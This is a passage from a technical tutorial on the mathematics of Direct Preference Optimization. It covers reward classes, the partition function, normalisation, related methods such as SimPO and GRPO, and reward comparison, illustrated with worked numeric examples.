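In the example, the log-ratios are log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for A, log(0.2/0.25) = −0.223 for B and log(0.6/0.25) = 0.875 for C. Adding log Z = 0.916 to each recovers the original rewards of 0, 0.693 and 1.792.

We can't use this formula to recover a reward from the policy alone, because Z(x) depends on the reward. Given only π*, the reference and β, we can calculate the log-ratios but not log Z, which contains the unknown constant. Log Z is 0.916 for the original rewards and 5.916 if we add 5 to each of them, and the policy is the same in both cases.

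We can remove it by subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward. Call this operation P:

P(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

P has these properties:

- **It stays in the class.** P subtracts the same number from the rewards of all responses to a prompt, so P(r) belongs to the same class as r.
- **It gives the same result for every member.** If r' = r + f, then β log Z'(x) = f(x) + β log Z(x). Subtracting this from r' removes f(x) and leaves P(r).
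- **The result is a log-ratio reward.** By the inverted formula, P(r) = β log(π*/π_ref), where π* is the best policy for the whole class.

Together, these properties prove Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, which states that every reward class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). They do not yet rule out a second reward of this form in the same class that P does not produce.

To rule it out, suppose that a class contains log-ratio rewards for two policies, π and π'. The two rewards differ by some f(x):

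β log( π'(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + f(x)

Suppose two log-ratio rewards in the same class come from policies π and π', and the second reward equals the first plus f(x), a function of the prompt alone. The reference cancels, which leaves π'(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β). Both policies sum to one over all responses, so summing both sides gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β). Therefore f(x) is zero and the two rewards are the same. The log-ratio reward is the only member of its class for which the normalizer Z(x) equals one. Other rules, such as making the average reward zero, would pick a different member.

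The sum over responses is the essential step of this proof. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states a similar theorem for single tokens instead of whole responses, but its uniqueness argument concludes only that the log-ratio reward is unique up to a shift that does not depend on the token. This is weaker than the theorem, because every member of a class is unique up to such a shift. Summing the next-token probabilities would show that the shift is zero and complete the proof.

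The chosen representative depends on β and the reference as well as on people's preferences. All three rewards below belong to the class of the example's true rewards:

| Reference (A, B, C) | β | Best policy | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.916, −0.223, 0.875 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 0.341, 0.241, 0.418 | −0.765, −0.072, 1.027 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0.111, 0.222, 0.667 | −1.099, −0.405, 0.693 |

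In every row, B's reward is 0.693 higher than A's and C's is 1.792 higher than A's, so all three rows fit the comparisons equally well. In the last row, the best policy is also the distribution of people's first choices under the Plackett-Luce model, but only because the reference is uniform and β = 1.

The highest possible penalised score for any reward is β log Z(x), so for the log-ratio reward it is zero on every prompt. P shifts the rewards for each prompt so that the best policy's average reward equals its KL penalty. In the first row, both are 0.297.

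Conversely, any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the best policy for its own log-ratio reward, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. In the example, the mixed policy (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) has log-ratios of −0.693, 0 and 0.693. It would be the best policy if people preferred B to A and C to B with probability 2/3 and C to A with probability 4/5, but it is not the best policy for the true rewards. The reference policy has log-ratios of zero, so it is the best policy when people are indifferent between all responses. With β and the reference fixed, each positive policy corresponds to one reward class, so searching over policies is equivalent to searching over reward classes.

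### The conditions behind the theorem

The main text of the DPO paper proves Theorem 1 "under mild assumptions", which the appendix lists as β > 0 and a reference policy that assigns positive probability to every response for every prompt. If there are infinitely many possible responses, Z(x) must also be finite, a condition the appendix omits.

Suppose the reference is (0.5, 0.5, 0), giving C no probability. The KL penalty is then infinite for any policy that can produce C, so the best policy is (1/3, 2/3, 0) whether C's reward is 1.792, −100 or 1,000. Rewards from many classes therefore share the same best policy, and the converse of Lemma 2 fails. C's log-ratio would be the logarithm of 0/0, which is undefined.

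Language models meet this condition in principle. Their last step is the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each possible next token's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has a positive probability, and so does every complete response. This is also true of the trained policy, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the condition for both policies. The policy "Always C" fails the condition, and no finite rewards make it the best policy.

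Z(x) is finite if there are finitely many responses and their rewards are finite. If responses can be arbitrarily long, however, Z(x) may be infinite. Suppose there is one response of each length n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with reference probability 1/2ⁿ and reward n. With β = 1, the terms of Z(x) are (e/2)ⁿ, or about 1.36ⁿ, so their sum is infinite. There is also no best policy, because a policy that always gives the response of length n has a reward of n and a penalty of n log 2, and its score of about 0.307n increases without limit as n grows.

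This class of rewards contains no log-ratio reward, because no constant can reduce an infinite sum to one. With β = 2, the terms of Z shrink as 0.824ⁿ, and Z is about 4.69. The same rewards then have a best policy, because the stronger penalty outweighs the gains from length. Limiting either the response length or the reward from above guarantees a finite Z for any β. Developers normally impose a maximum length, so the requirement that Z be finite rarely matters in practice, but without it Theorem 1 is false for some reward classes.

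### The DPO loss

To obtain the DPO loss, we substitute the inverted formula for both rewards in the Bradley-Terry model:

P( y₁ ≻ y₂ | x ) = σ( [ β log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) + β log Z(x) ] − [ β log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) + β log Z(x) ] )

The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. The policy π* is unknown, so DPO replaces it with the policy in training, π, and looks for the π under which the recorded choices are most probable:

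L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

This is the loss for an ordinary reward model with the log-ratio reward in place of r. Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of the two policies. Each is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Training does not require the model to generate text.

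With unlimited Bradley-Terry data that connect all the responses, the rewards that minimise the reward-model loss are exactly the members of the true reward class. Theorem 1 shows that this class contains a log-ratio reward, and the uniqueness proof shows that it contains only one, so only that log-ratio reward minimises the loss. Its policy is π*, so minimising the DPO loss over all policies gives the same result as fitting a reward model perfectly and then maximising the penalised objective perfectly.

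In the example, the log-ratio rewards of −0.916, −0.223 and 0.875 give the following values:

| Comparison | Difference in log-ratio reward | Predicted probability | Loss if the first response wins | Loss if the second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.693 | 2/3 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| C against A | 1.792 | 6/7 | 0.154 | 1.946 |
| C against B | 1.099 | 3/4 | 0.288 | 1.386 |

The predicted probabilities match people's true preferences. If each pair appears equally often, the average loss is 0.536, the lowest any policy can achieve. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every log-ratio is zero, every predicted probability is 1/2, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

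The DPO loss and the penalised objective have the same best policy, but they can rank other policies differently:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Penalised score (higher is better) | DPO loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best: 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.916 | 0.536 |
| Mixed: 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.896 | 0.545 |
| 0.05, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.712 | 0.721 |
| Reference: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.621 | 0.693 |
| Always C: 0, 0, 1 | 0.405 | Infinite |

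The third policy beats the reference on the penalised score but has a higher DPO loss. It implies odds of 18 to 1 that B beats A, when the true odds are 2 to 1, and the logistic loss penalises such overconfidence heavily. "Always C" has an infinite loss because it implies that C never loses, and C sometimes does. If a model cannot represent the best policy, DPO and the two-stage procedure can therefore end at different policies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest available fit to the preference probabilities, with more weight on pairs that are more common in the data.

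The gradient of the loss shows how training reaches the best policy. For each comparison, Rafailov and colleagues show that an update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to

β · σ( reward of y_l − reward of y_w )

where both rewards are log-ratio rewards. At the start of training the σ term is 1/2 for every comparison. Once the policy is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), a record in which B beat A has a weight of 1/3, and a record in which A beat B has a weight of 2/3. The first kind of record is twice as common as the second, so on average their effects cancel and training stops moving the policy.

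Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler loss without this weighting, which raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones. The model's summaries degenerated into long repetitions of the word "when". They attribute this to lowering the probability of rejected text without limit.

They also compared DPO with PPO on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier provided both the preferences and the final scores. Across 22 training runs covering several methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO for a given KL divergence from the reference, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. In theory, the two methods have the same best policies on this task. The gap must therefore come from how close each method got to them, and it might be smaller with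 better-tuned PPO.

### Cancellation and normalisation

Z(x) cancels in the DPO loss, as would any other function of the prompt, because the two responses in a comparison share a prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* writes the reward as β times the log-ratio plus an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which cancels. The same cancellation occurs in rankings.

Cancellation explains why we can ignore Z(x) when fitting the data. It does not explain why the function that we end up with is the best policy. That depends on normalisation, the fact that the policy's probabilities sum to one. If we put the log-ratio reward for a policy π into the formula for the partition function, the reference cancels from each term:

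Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1

So Z(x) is one for this reward, and the general formula for the best policy reduces to π. Rafailov and colleagues present Z(x) = 1 as the constraint that selects one reward from each class. The softmax function enforces this constraint because its output sums to one at every token. If all responses must end within some maximum length, the probabilities of complete responses then also sum to one.

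To see what normalisation contributes, replace π in the DPO loss with a function g(x, y) that is positive but need not sum to one. The prompt-only terms still cancel, so the loss can fit the comparisons just as well. But any reward r now has the form β log(g/π_ref), since we can simply set g = π_ref · exp(r/β). All members of the class qualify, and the loss cannot choose between them:

| g (A, B, C) | Sum | β log(g/π_ref) | DPO loss |
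|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1 | −0.916, −0.223, 0.875 | 0.536 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 2.5 | 0, 0.693, 1.792 | 0.536 |
| 74.2, 74.2, 222.6 | 371 | 5, 5.693, 6.792 | 0.536 |

An unnormalised g also does not give us a usable policy. To generate responses with the right probabilities, we would have to divide g by its sum over all possible responses. That is easy with three responses, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Similarly, an ordinary reward model and the reference together define the best policy only up to this normalising sum, so developers need reinforcement learning to approximate that policy. DPO avoids the problem because the model it trains is already a normalised policy.

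Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, observe that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same number M leaves the DPO loss unchanged. They conclude that the best policy is undefined when there are too few constraints. This is correct if the dataset compares only some of the responses to a prompt, because the probabilities of the other responses can change to keep the total at one. If the comparisons connect all the responses, every probability would have to be multiplied by M to leave the loss unchanged. The new probabilities would sum to M, so M must be one.

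In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) conflate cancellation with normalisation. DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. They attribute this to the absence of Z(x) from the loss, which they think gives training no reason to keep Z(x) accurate. In their example, the reference gives three responses likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data contain one comparison, between the first two. Training lowers the likelihoods of those two and leaves the third at 0.3, so the sum falls below one. Dividing by this smaller sum then raises the third response's probability.

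A language model's policy never goes through this intermediate stage. Softmax keeps the model's partition function at one throughout training, as Im and colleagues note, so if the two compared responses lose probability, other responses gain it in the same update. The effect they describe is real, but the loss allows it because comparing the first two responses gives no information about the third.

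Their remedy is reasonable under either explanation. It penalizes changes in the total length-adjusted probability of the two compared responses. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it improved scores on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by more than 20% in relative terms.

### Preferred answers that are not more probable

In the example, people prefer B to A two times in three, yet the best policy gives each a probability of 0.2. The reference gave A twice the probability of B, and B's higher reward doubles B's odds relative to A, so the two effects cancel. The log-ratio reward still ranks B above A, at −0.223 against −0.916, because it measures how far each response's probability has moved from the reference, and training lowered A's probability more than B's.

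Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, see cases like this as evidence of a flaw in DPO's derivation. They argue that substituting π* into the Bradley-Terry model assumes that π* gives the preferred response the higher probability, and that DPO and standard reward-based training are equivalent only if this holds for every pair in the data. A and B violate that condition, but the DPO formula still gives the correct probability of 2/3.

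With a more lopsided reference of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the best policy is (0.5, 0.125, 0.375), and A, the worst response, is now the most probable. The log-ratio rewards are −0.470, 0.223 and 1.322. B's reward still exceeds A's by 0.693 and C's still exceeds A's by 1.792, so every predicted preference is correct. The substitution is algebraic, so it works regardless of which response is more probable.

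Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck when the reference strongly disfavours the preferred response, because the gradient becomes too weak. The weight on a comparison does fall as the policy moves away from the reference in the preferred direction, but it starts at 1/2 for every pair, however lopsided the reference is. With Bradley-Terry data, training stops at π*, where the gradients from wins and losses cancel. If the data contain only wins for one response, the gradients never cancel, and training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' log-ratios.

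They are right to warn, though, that a policy can have the lowest possible DPO loss and still favour answers that people reject. They acknowledge that standard penalised training can also produce such a policy, but they claim that the two methods then optimise fundamentally different objectives. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data that connect all the responses, however, both methods have the same best policy, π*, so the problem comes from the KL penalty and a poor reference, which both methods share. Their own method adds a constraint that pushes the policy to favour the preferred answer. This different goal may well be better, but the good benchmark results they report for the method do not show that DPO's derivation is wrong.

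Real models show a similar gap between the reward and the policy. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. On held-out pairs, they checked how often the better answer had the higher log-ratio reward and how often it had the higher probability:

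| β | Better answer has higher log-ratio reward | Better answer has higher probability | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | (all zero) | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

The formula for π* predicts the trend in the third column, since a smaller β lets the reward outweigh the reference's odds. In the running example, A is more probable than B at β = 2, equally probable at β = 1 and half as probable at β = 0.5. Length may also contribute to the gap in real data. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer responses are usually less probable, and a long, good answer can be less probable than a short, bad one. The model with the best AlpacaEval 2 score, at β = 0.01, still gave the worse answer the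 higher probability in about 40% of pairs.

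## Other conventions for fixing the free constant

The log-ratio reward is only one way to choose a representative from each reward class. Any rule that settles the constant f(x) for every prompt will do. In the running example, with β = 1, five such rules give these rewards:

| Rule | A | B | C | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's reward is zero | 0 | 0.693 | 1.792 | One named response per prompt |
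| Rewards sum to zero | −0.828 | −0.135 | 0.963 | The full list of responses |
| Average reward under the reference is zero | −0.621 | 0.072 | 1.171 | The reference policy |
| Reward equals β log(π/π_ref) | −0.916 | −0.223 | 0.875 | The reference policy and β |
| Reward equals β log π | −2.197 | −1.504 | −0.405 | β |

All five predict the same choices and, with a KL penalty, have the same best policy, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

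The last two rules also contain a policy of their own. For the log-ratio, it is the best policy just mentioned. For β log π, it is (1/9, 2/9, 6/9), the policy that was best under a uniform reference. With the example's own reference, this policy scores 0.888 on the penalised objective, slightly below the maximum of 0.916. It is the best policy for a different objective, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy:

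E[ r(x, y) ] + β · H(π),  where H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x)

Liu and colleagues, in their study of reference policies, prove that training with β log π as the reward is equivalent to maximising expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The proof follows the DPO derivation without the reference policy, so the best policy is proportional to exp(r/β). The entropy bonus equals a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, apart from a constant.

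A uniform reference makes little difference with three sensible responses, but most strings of tokens are nonsense. Suppose the example also had 100 nonsense responses, each with a reward of −3, and the reference gave them a combined probability of 0.001. The best policy under the KL penalty would give them a combined probability of about 0.00002, while the best policy under the entropy bonus would give them about 0.36.

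When Liu and colleagues trained their Mistral model with β log π, its best AlpacaEval 2 score was 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO. The β log π model's answers were about twice as long.

### Centring in the early papers

Developers who train a separate reward model also have to choose a value for the constant. Ziegler and colleagues normalized theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 over prompts from the dataset and responses from the initial model, to keep its scale consistent during training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes adding a bias to InstructGPT's reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of 0.

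Both procedures choose a single constant for the whole reward model, so the differences in f(x) between prompts remain. Rafailov and colleagues say that earlier practice made the average reward zero for every prompt, a stronger condition than either of these papers describes.

Subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt does remove f(x). One option is to use the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt as the baseline, which is the first rule in the table with the human answer in place of A. Rafailov and colleagues call this baseline a single-sample estimate of β log Z(x), the term that DPO's log-ratio removes.

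A single response from the reference gives only a rough estimate of log Z. In the example, the estimate is 0, 0.693 or 1.792, with an average of 0.621, whereas log Z is 0.916. The average is too low because the logarithm of an average is larger than the average of the logarithms. Using a human answer adds another error, because it is not a sample from the reference. These errors don't change the best policy.

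### Baselines and gradient variance

Reinforcement learning estimates how to change the policy from sampled responses. For a sampled response y, the estimate is

( r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − b(x) ) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and b(x) is the baseline. On average over responses, the baseline contributes nothing:

Σ_y π(y|x) · b(x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = b(x) · ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b(x) · ∇1 = 0

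An arbitrary constant in the reward therefore has no effect on the average gradient or the best policy. It can, however, make individual estimates much noisier. To measure this in the example, let a softmax over three adjustable scores produce the policy, start from the reference, and sample one response. The table adds up the variances of the three components of the gradient:

| Reward used, without a further baseline | Variance of the estimate |
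|---|---|
| Original rewards plus 5 | 21.69 |
| β log π | 1.25 |
| A's reward is zero | 0.62 |
| Average under the reference is zero | 0.19 |
| Log-ratio | 0.15 |

The average gradient is the same in every row, but training would need about 35 times as many samples to estimate it equally accurately if 5 were added to the original rewards. The log-ratio does well here, but it is not always the best choice, and the ideal baseline changes with the policy.

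PPO usually trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. This removes f(x) to the extent that the network has learned it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples several responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. As given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the adjusted reward, or advantage, of response i is

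A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

In GRPO, all the responses in a group share a prompt, so f(x) cancels exactly. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an algorithm with access to the policy's true value function.

Another method standardises rewards over a whole batch, which usually contains many prompts. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) presents this as a way to reduce gradient variance. Suppose a batch contains responses A and C to each of two prompts, and the reward model gives the same rewards for both prompts, except that it adds 5 to each reward on the second.

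| Response | Reward | Minus the prompt's mean | Minus the batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, A | 0 | −0.896 | −3.396 |
| Prompt 1, C | 1.792 | 0.896 | −1.604 |
| Prompt 2, A | 5 | −0.896 | 1.604 |
| Prompt 2, C | 6.792 | 0.896 | 3.396 |

Subtracting the batch mean gives the better response to prompt 1 a negative value and the worse response to prompt 2 a positive one. These errors average out over many batches, so they only add noise.

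Dividing by the batch's standard deviation is more serious because it can change the best policy. The standard deviation in this batch is 2.66, but it would be 0.90 without the extra 5. If training applies a KL penalty with β = 1 after the division, the best policy for each prompt is about (0.38, 0.25, 0.37) with the extra 5 and (0.17, 0.19, 0.64) without it, because the arbitrary constant changes the scale of the rewards. The same can happen with Ziegler and colleagues' normalisation, since its variance also includes differences between prompts.

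GRPO avoids this problem because it divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which f(x) does not affect. But the division still changes the balance between reward and KL penalty, by a different amount for each group. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, gives an example with four responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If a group contains only the best two, their advantages differ by 2.0. If it contains all four, the advantages of those two responses differ by about 0.9.

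### SimPO's length-normalised reward

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a reference. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the reward as

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. This is β times the average log-probability per token. Without the division by length, longer responses tend to have lower rewards, so when the preferred response is the longer one, training has to inflate its probability to compensate. Meng and colleagues found that removing the division led to longer, lower-quality text.

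With a finite set of responses, each reward class contains exactly one reward of this form. To prove it, take any reward r in the class and look for a constant c such that r + c has SimPO's form. The policy must then be

π(y|x) = exp( |y| · (r(x, y) + c) / β )

As c rises from minus infinity to infinity, the sum of these quantities over all responses rises continuously from zero to infinity, so it equals one at exactly one value of c.

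Suppose A in the example has one token and B and C have two each. With u = exp(c), the policy's probabilities are u, (2u)² and (6u)². These sum to 1, so u + 40u² = 1 and u is about 0.146. The policy is then (0.146, 0.085, 0.769), and the SimPO rewards are −1.923, −1.230 and −0.132. These rewards differ from one another by the same amounts as the original rewards, so they predict the same choices.

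This policy is not the best one for those rewards under the KL penalty. It scores 0.845 on that objective, while (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) scores 0.916. It maximises the average of

r(x, y) + (β/|y|) · ( 1 − log π(y|x) )

instead. We can check this by differentiating the average with respect to π(y|x), which gives r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x). At the maximum, this must be the same for every response, and for the SimPO policy it always equals −c.

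Meng and colleagues argue that their reward is closer than DPO's to how a model generates text. They found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. But a model samples a response according to its total probability, not its average per token. In the example, B has a higher SimPO reward than A, yet the policy produces A more often (with probability 0.146, against 0.085 for B).

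SimPO's full loss also subtracts a margin, γ, from the reward difference before applying the logistic function. With a positive margin, the fitted reward is generally outside the true class. If people prefer B to A with probability 2/3 and γ = 0.5, the reward difference that minimises the loss for this pair is 0.90, while the true difference is 0.69.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive the β log π part of SimPO from the entropy objective. They acknowledge that the length normalisation and the margin do not follow from that derivation and are practical additions.

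SimPO nevertheless works well on some benchmarks. Starting from a Mistral base model, Meng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions graded from 1 to 10, the two methods scored about the same. A policy can give better answers without maximizing the KL-penalized reward, because that objective is only a means to good answers.

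The entropy bonus was less successful when Çağatan and Akgün used it in reinforcement learning with freshly sampled responses. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries. Every model with an entropy bonus soon over-optimised the reward model at a learning rate where training with a KL penalty remained stable. Lower learning rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well without the bonus. They ran each setting only once, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

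### Multi-objective DPO and what is special about the log-ratio

Developers often want a model to be both helpful and harmless, and may have separate data on each. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extend DPO to this case. They first fit a reward model for one of the goals, then train a policy on comparisons about the other. Let r be the reward behind these comparisons and w its weight, and let g(x, y) be the first reward model's score multiplied by its own weight. The aim is to maximise w · r + g minus the KL penalty. Applying the DPO formula to this combined reward and solving for r gives

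r(x, y) = ( β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − g(x, y) ) / w + (β/w) log Z(x)

The Z(x) term again cancels in comparisons, as does any term in g that depends only on the prompt. The remaining expression is another representative of r's class, and its policy is the best one for the combined reward.

Suppose the rewards in the running example measure helpfulness and the harmlessness rewards are (0, 0.693, −1.792), so that C is both the most helpful and the most harmful answer. With equal weights of 1/2, the best policy is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Without the Z(x) term, the new formula gives helpfulness rewards of −0.446, 0.247 and 1.345. The differences between these rewards are the same as between the original ones. Zhou and colleagues report that, in tests on safety and long-form question answering, their method matched or outperformed existing methods and used a third of the computation of multi-objective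 reinforcement learning.

| Form of the reward | Policy in the example (A, B, C) | Objective that this policy maximises |
|---|---|---|
| β log(π/π_ref) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Reward minus KL penalty |
| β log π | 0.111, 0.222, 0.667 | Reward plus entropy bonus |
| (β/\|y\|) log π | 0.146, 0.085, 0.769 | Average of r + (β/\|y\|)(1 − log π) |
| (β log(π/π_ref) − g)/w | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | w · r + g minus KL penalty |

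Each of these forms selects exactly one reward from each class, and each has a policy whose probabilities sum to one. Only the log-ratio's policy is also the best policy for the selected reward under the KL penalty, so fitting the log-ratio to comparisons also completes the penalised training. If developers wanted an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, β log π would have this property.

### Operations that respect the class

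The choice of representative does not matter as long as later steps give the same result for every reward function in the class. Ranking the responses to one prompt meets this condition, as does best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward.

Which responses pass a fixed reward threshold depends on the choice of constant. If the rule is to accept any response whose reward exceeds 1, only C passes under the original rewards, all three responses pass after 5 is added to each reward, and none pass under the log-ratio rewards.

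Combining several rewards can cause the same problem. Take the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards from the previous example, and add 5 to all the harmlessness rewards:

| Combination | Before (A, B, C) | Best | After adding 5 (A, B, C) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0, 1.386, 0 | B | 5, 6.386, 5 | B |
| Minimum | 0, 0.693, −1.792 | B | 0, 0.693, 1.792 | C |
| Product | 0, 0.480, −3.210 | B | 0, 3.946, 5.748 | C |

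When two rewards are added with fixed weights, their unknown constants don't affect which response scores highest, because they add up to another constant. If the rewards are combined by taking their minimum or product, changing the constants can change which response scores highest, even though both sets of comparisons stay the same.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that any non-linear transformation of a reward is sensitive to its unknown constant. They therefore subtract the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt before applying log σ. The result is the log-probability that people prefer the response to the reference answer. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, adding the two transformed rewards gives the log-probability that the response beats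 the reference answer on both.

With A as the reference answer, those joint probabilities are 0.25 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.12 for C, so B is best. With C as the reference answer, they are 0.12, 0.23 and 0.25, so C is best. The result no longer depends on the unknown constants, but it does depend on the reference answer, so developers need a substantive reason for choosing it. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, their reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled responses to each prompt.

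### Comparing rewards and comparing objectives

To measure how similar two reward functions are, researchers also need to remove differences that do not matter. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance for sequential tasks. As *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains, EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form that removes potential shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as their distance. *STARC* (2023) generalises this to a family of distances that canonicalise rewards and normalise their size before measuring how far apart they are.

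With a single prompt, the analogous procedure is to subtract each reward function's mean, divide by its spread and compare the results. The distance between the original rewards and (5, 5.693, 6.792) is then zero. If all three responses count equally, the distance between the original rewards and (0, 1, 100), which ranks the responses in the same order, is about 0.19.

Doubling every reward also gives a distance of zero. This makes sense for tasks without a KL penalty, but it would be misleading for penalised fine-tuning, where the scale of the reward affects the best policy. The canonical form can also depend on rewards for situations outside the training data, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* warns that a learned reward may be inaccurate there.

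Gaikwad applies the idea of a canonical form to training objectives instead of rewards, and treats each objective as a series of operations on the difference between two responses' scores. An objective is reducible if these operations only add score differences, multiply by a weight that depends only on the prompt, and apply a strictly monotone function. Its canonical form uses scores that sum to zero over the responses to each prompt.

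Of the 33 objectives in the study, 25 are reducible and together have 14 distinct canonical forms. Ten of these, including DPO, share one form. GRPO is not reducible, because the difference between two responses' advantages depends on the rest of the group.

The proof that equivalent objectives have the same canonical form contains a gap. Two objectives count as equivalent in the proof if they rank responses in the same order, but this does not make their centred scores identical, as the proof requires. For example, the scores (0, 0.693, 1.792) and (0, 1, 100) give the same order but differ after centring.

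Gaikwad gives SimPO the same canonical form as ORPO, although ORPO compares odds instead of probabilities. Suppose two responses have geometric mean token probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. With β = 1, their SimPO rewards differ by log 2, or 0.693, but their log-odds differ by log 3, or 1.099. The two methods rank the responses in the same order but predict different preference probabilities.

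## Absolute scores and comparisons across prompts

DPO can ignore the partition function Z(x) because the two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. If they answer different prompts, their values of Z generally differ and don't cancel. Z also remains if training uses one scored response at a time, since there is no second response to cancel it.

### A second prompt

Suppose the running example has a second prompt with two responses, D and E. The reference policy gives each probability 0.5, and their rewards are ln 3 and ln 9. With β = 1, Z is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6, so the best policy is (0.25, 0.75).

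| Response | Prompt | Reward | log Z of its prompt | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.916 | −0.916 |
| B | 1 | 0.693 | 0.916 | −0.223 |
| C | 1 | 1.792 | 0.916 | 0.875 |
| D | 2 | 1.099 | 1.792 | −0.693 |
| E | 2 | 2.197 | 1.792 | 0.405 |

D has a higher reward than B but a lower log-ratio. If the Bradley-Terry model also holds between prompts, people prefer D to B with probability σ(1.099 − 0.693) = 0.6. The log-ratios alone give σ(−0.693 + 0.223), which is about 0.385, so they predict the wrong winner. The full formula for the difference is

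r(x₂, y₂) − r(x₁, y₁) = difference in log-ratio rewards + β log Z(x₂) − β log Z(x₁)

Here the last two terms add 1.792 − 0.916 = 0.875 to the log-ratio difference of −0.470. The result is 0.405, and σ(0.405) is 0.6.

The highest penalised score any policy can reach on a prompt is β log Z(x), so the log-ratio reward measures a response relative to that maximum for its own prompt. D is the worse of two good answers, while B is the middle answer in a weaker set.

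A better-trained policy would not solve this problem, because any policy that fits the comparisons within both prompts has exactly these log-ratios and so also gives 0.385 for D over B. If we added 5 to the rewards of D and E, people would prefer D to B more than 99% of the time, but the best policy would stay the same. The policy therefore contains no information about how good one prompt's answers are compared with another's.

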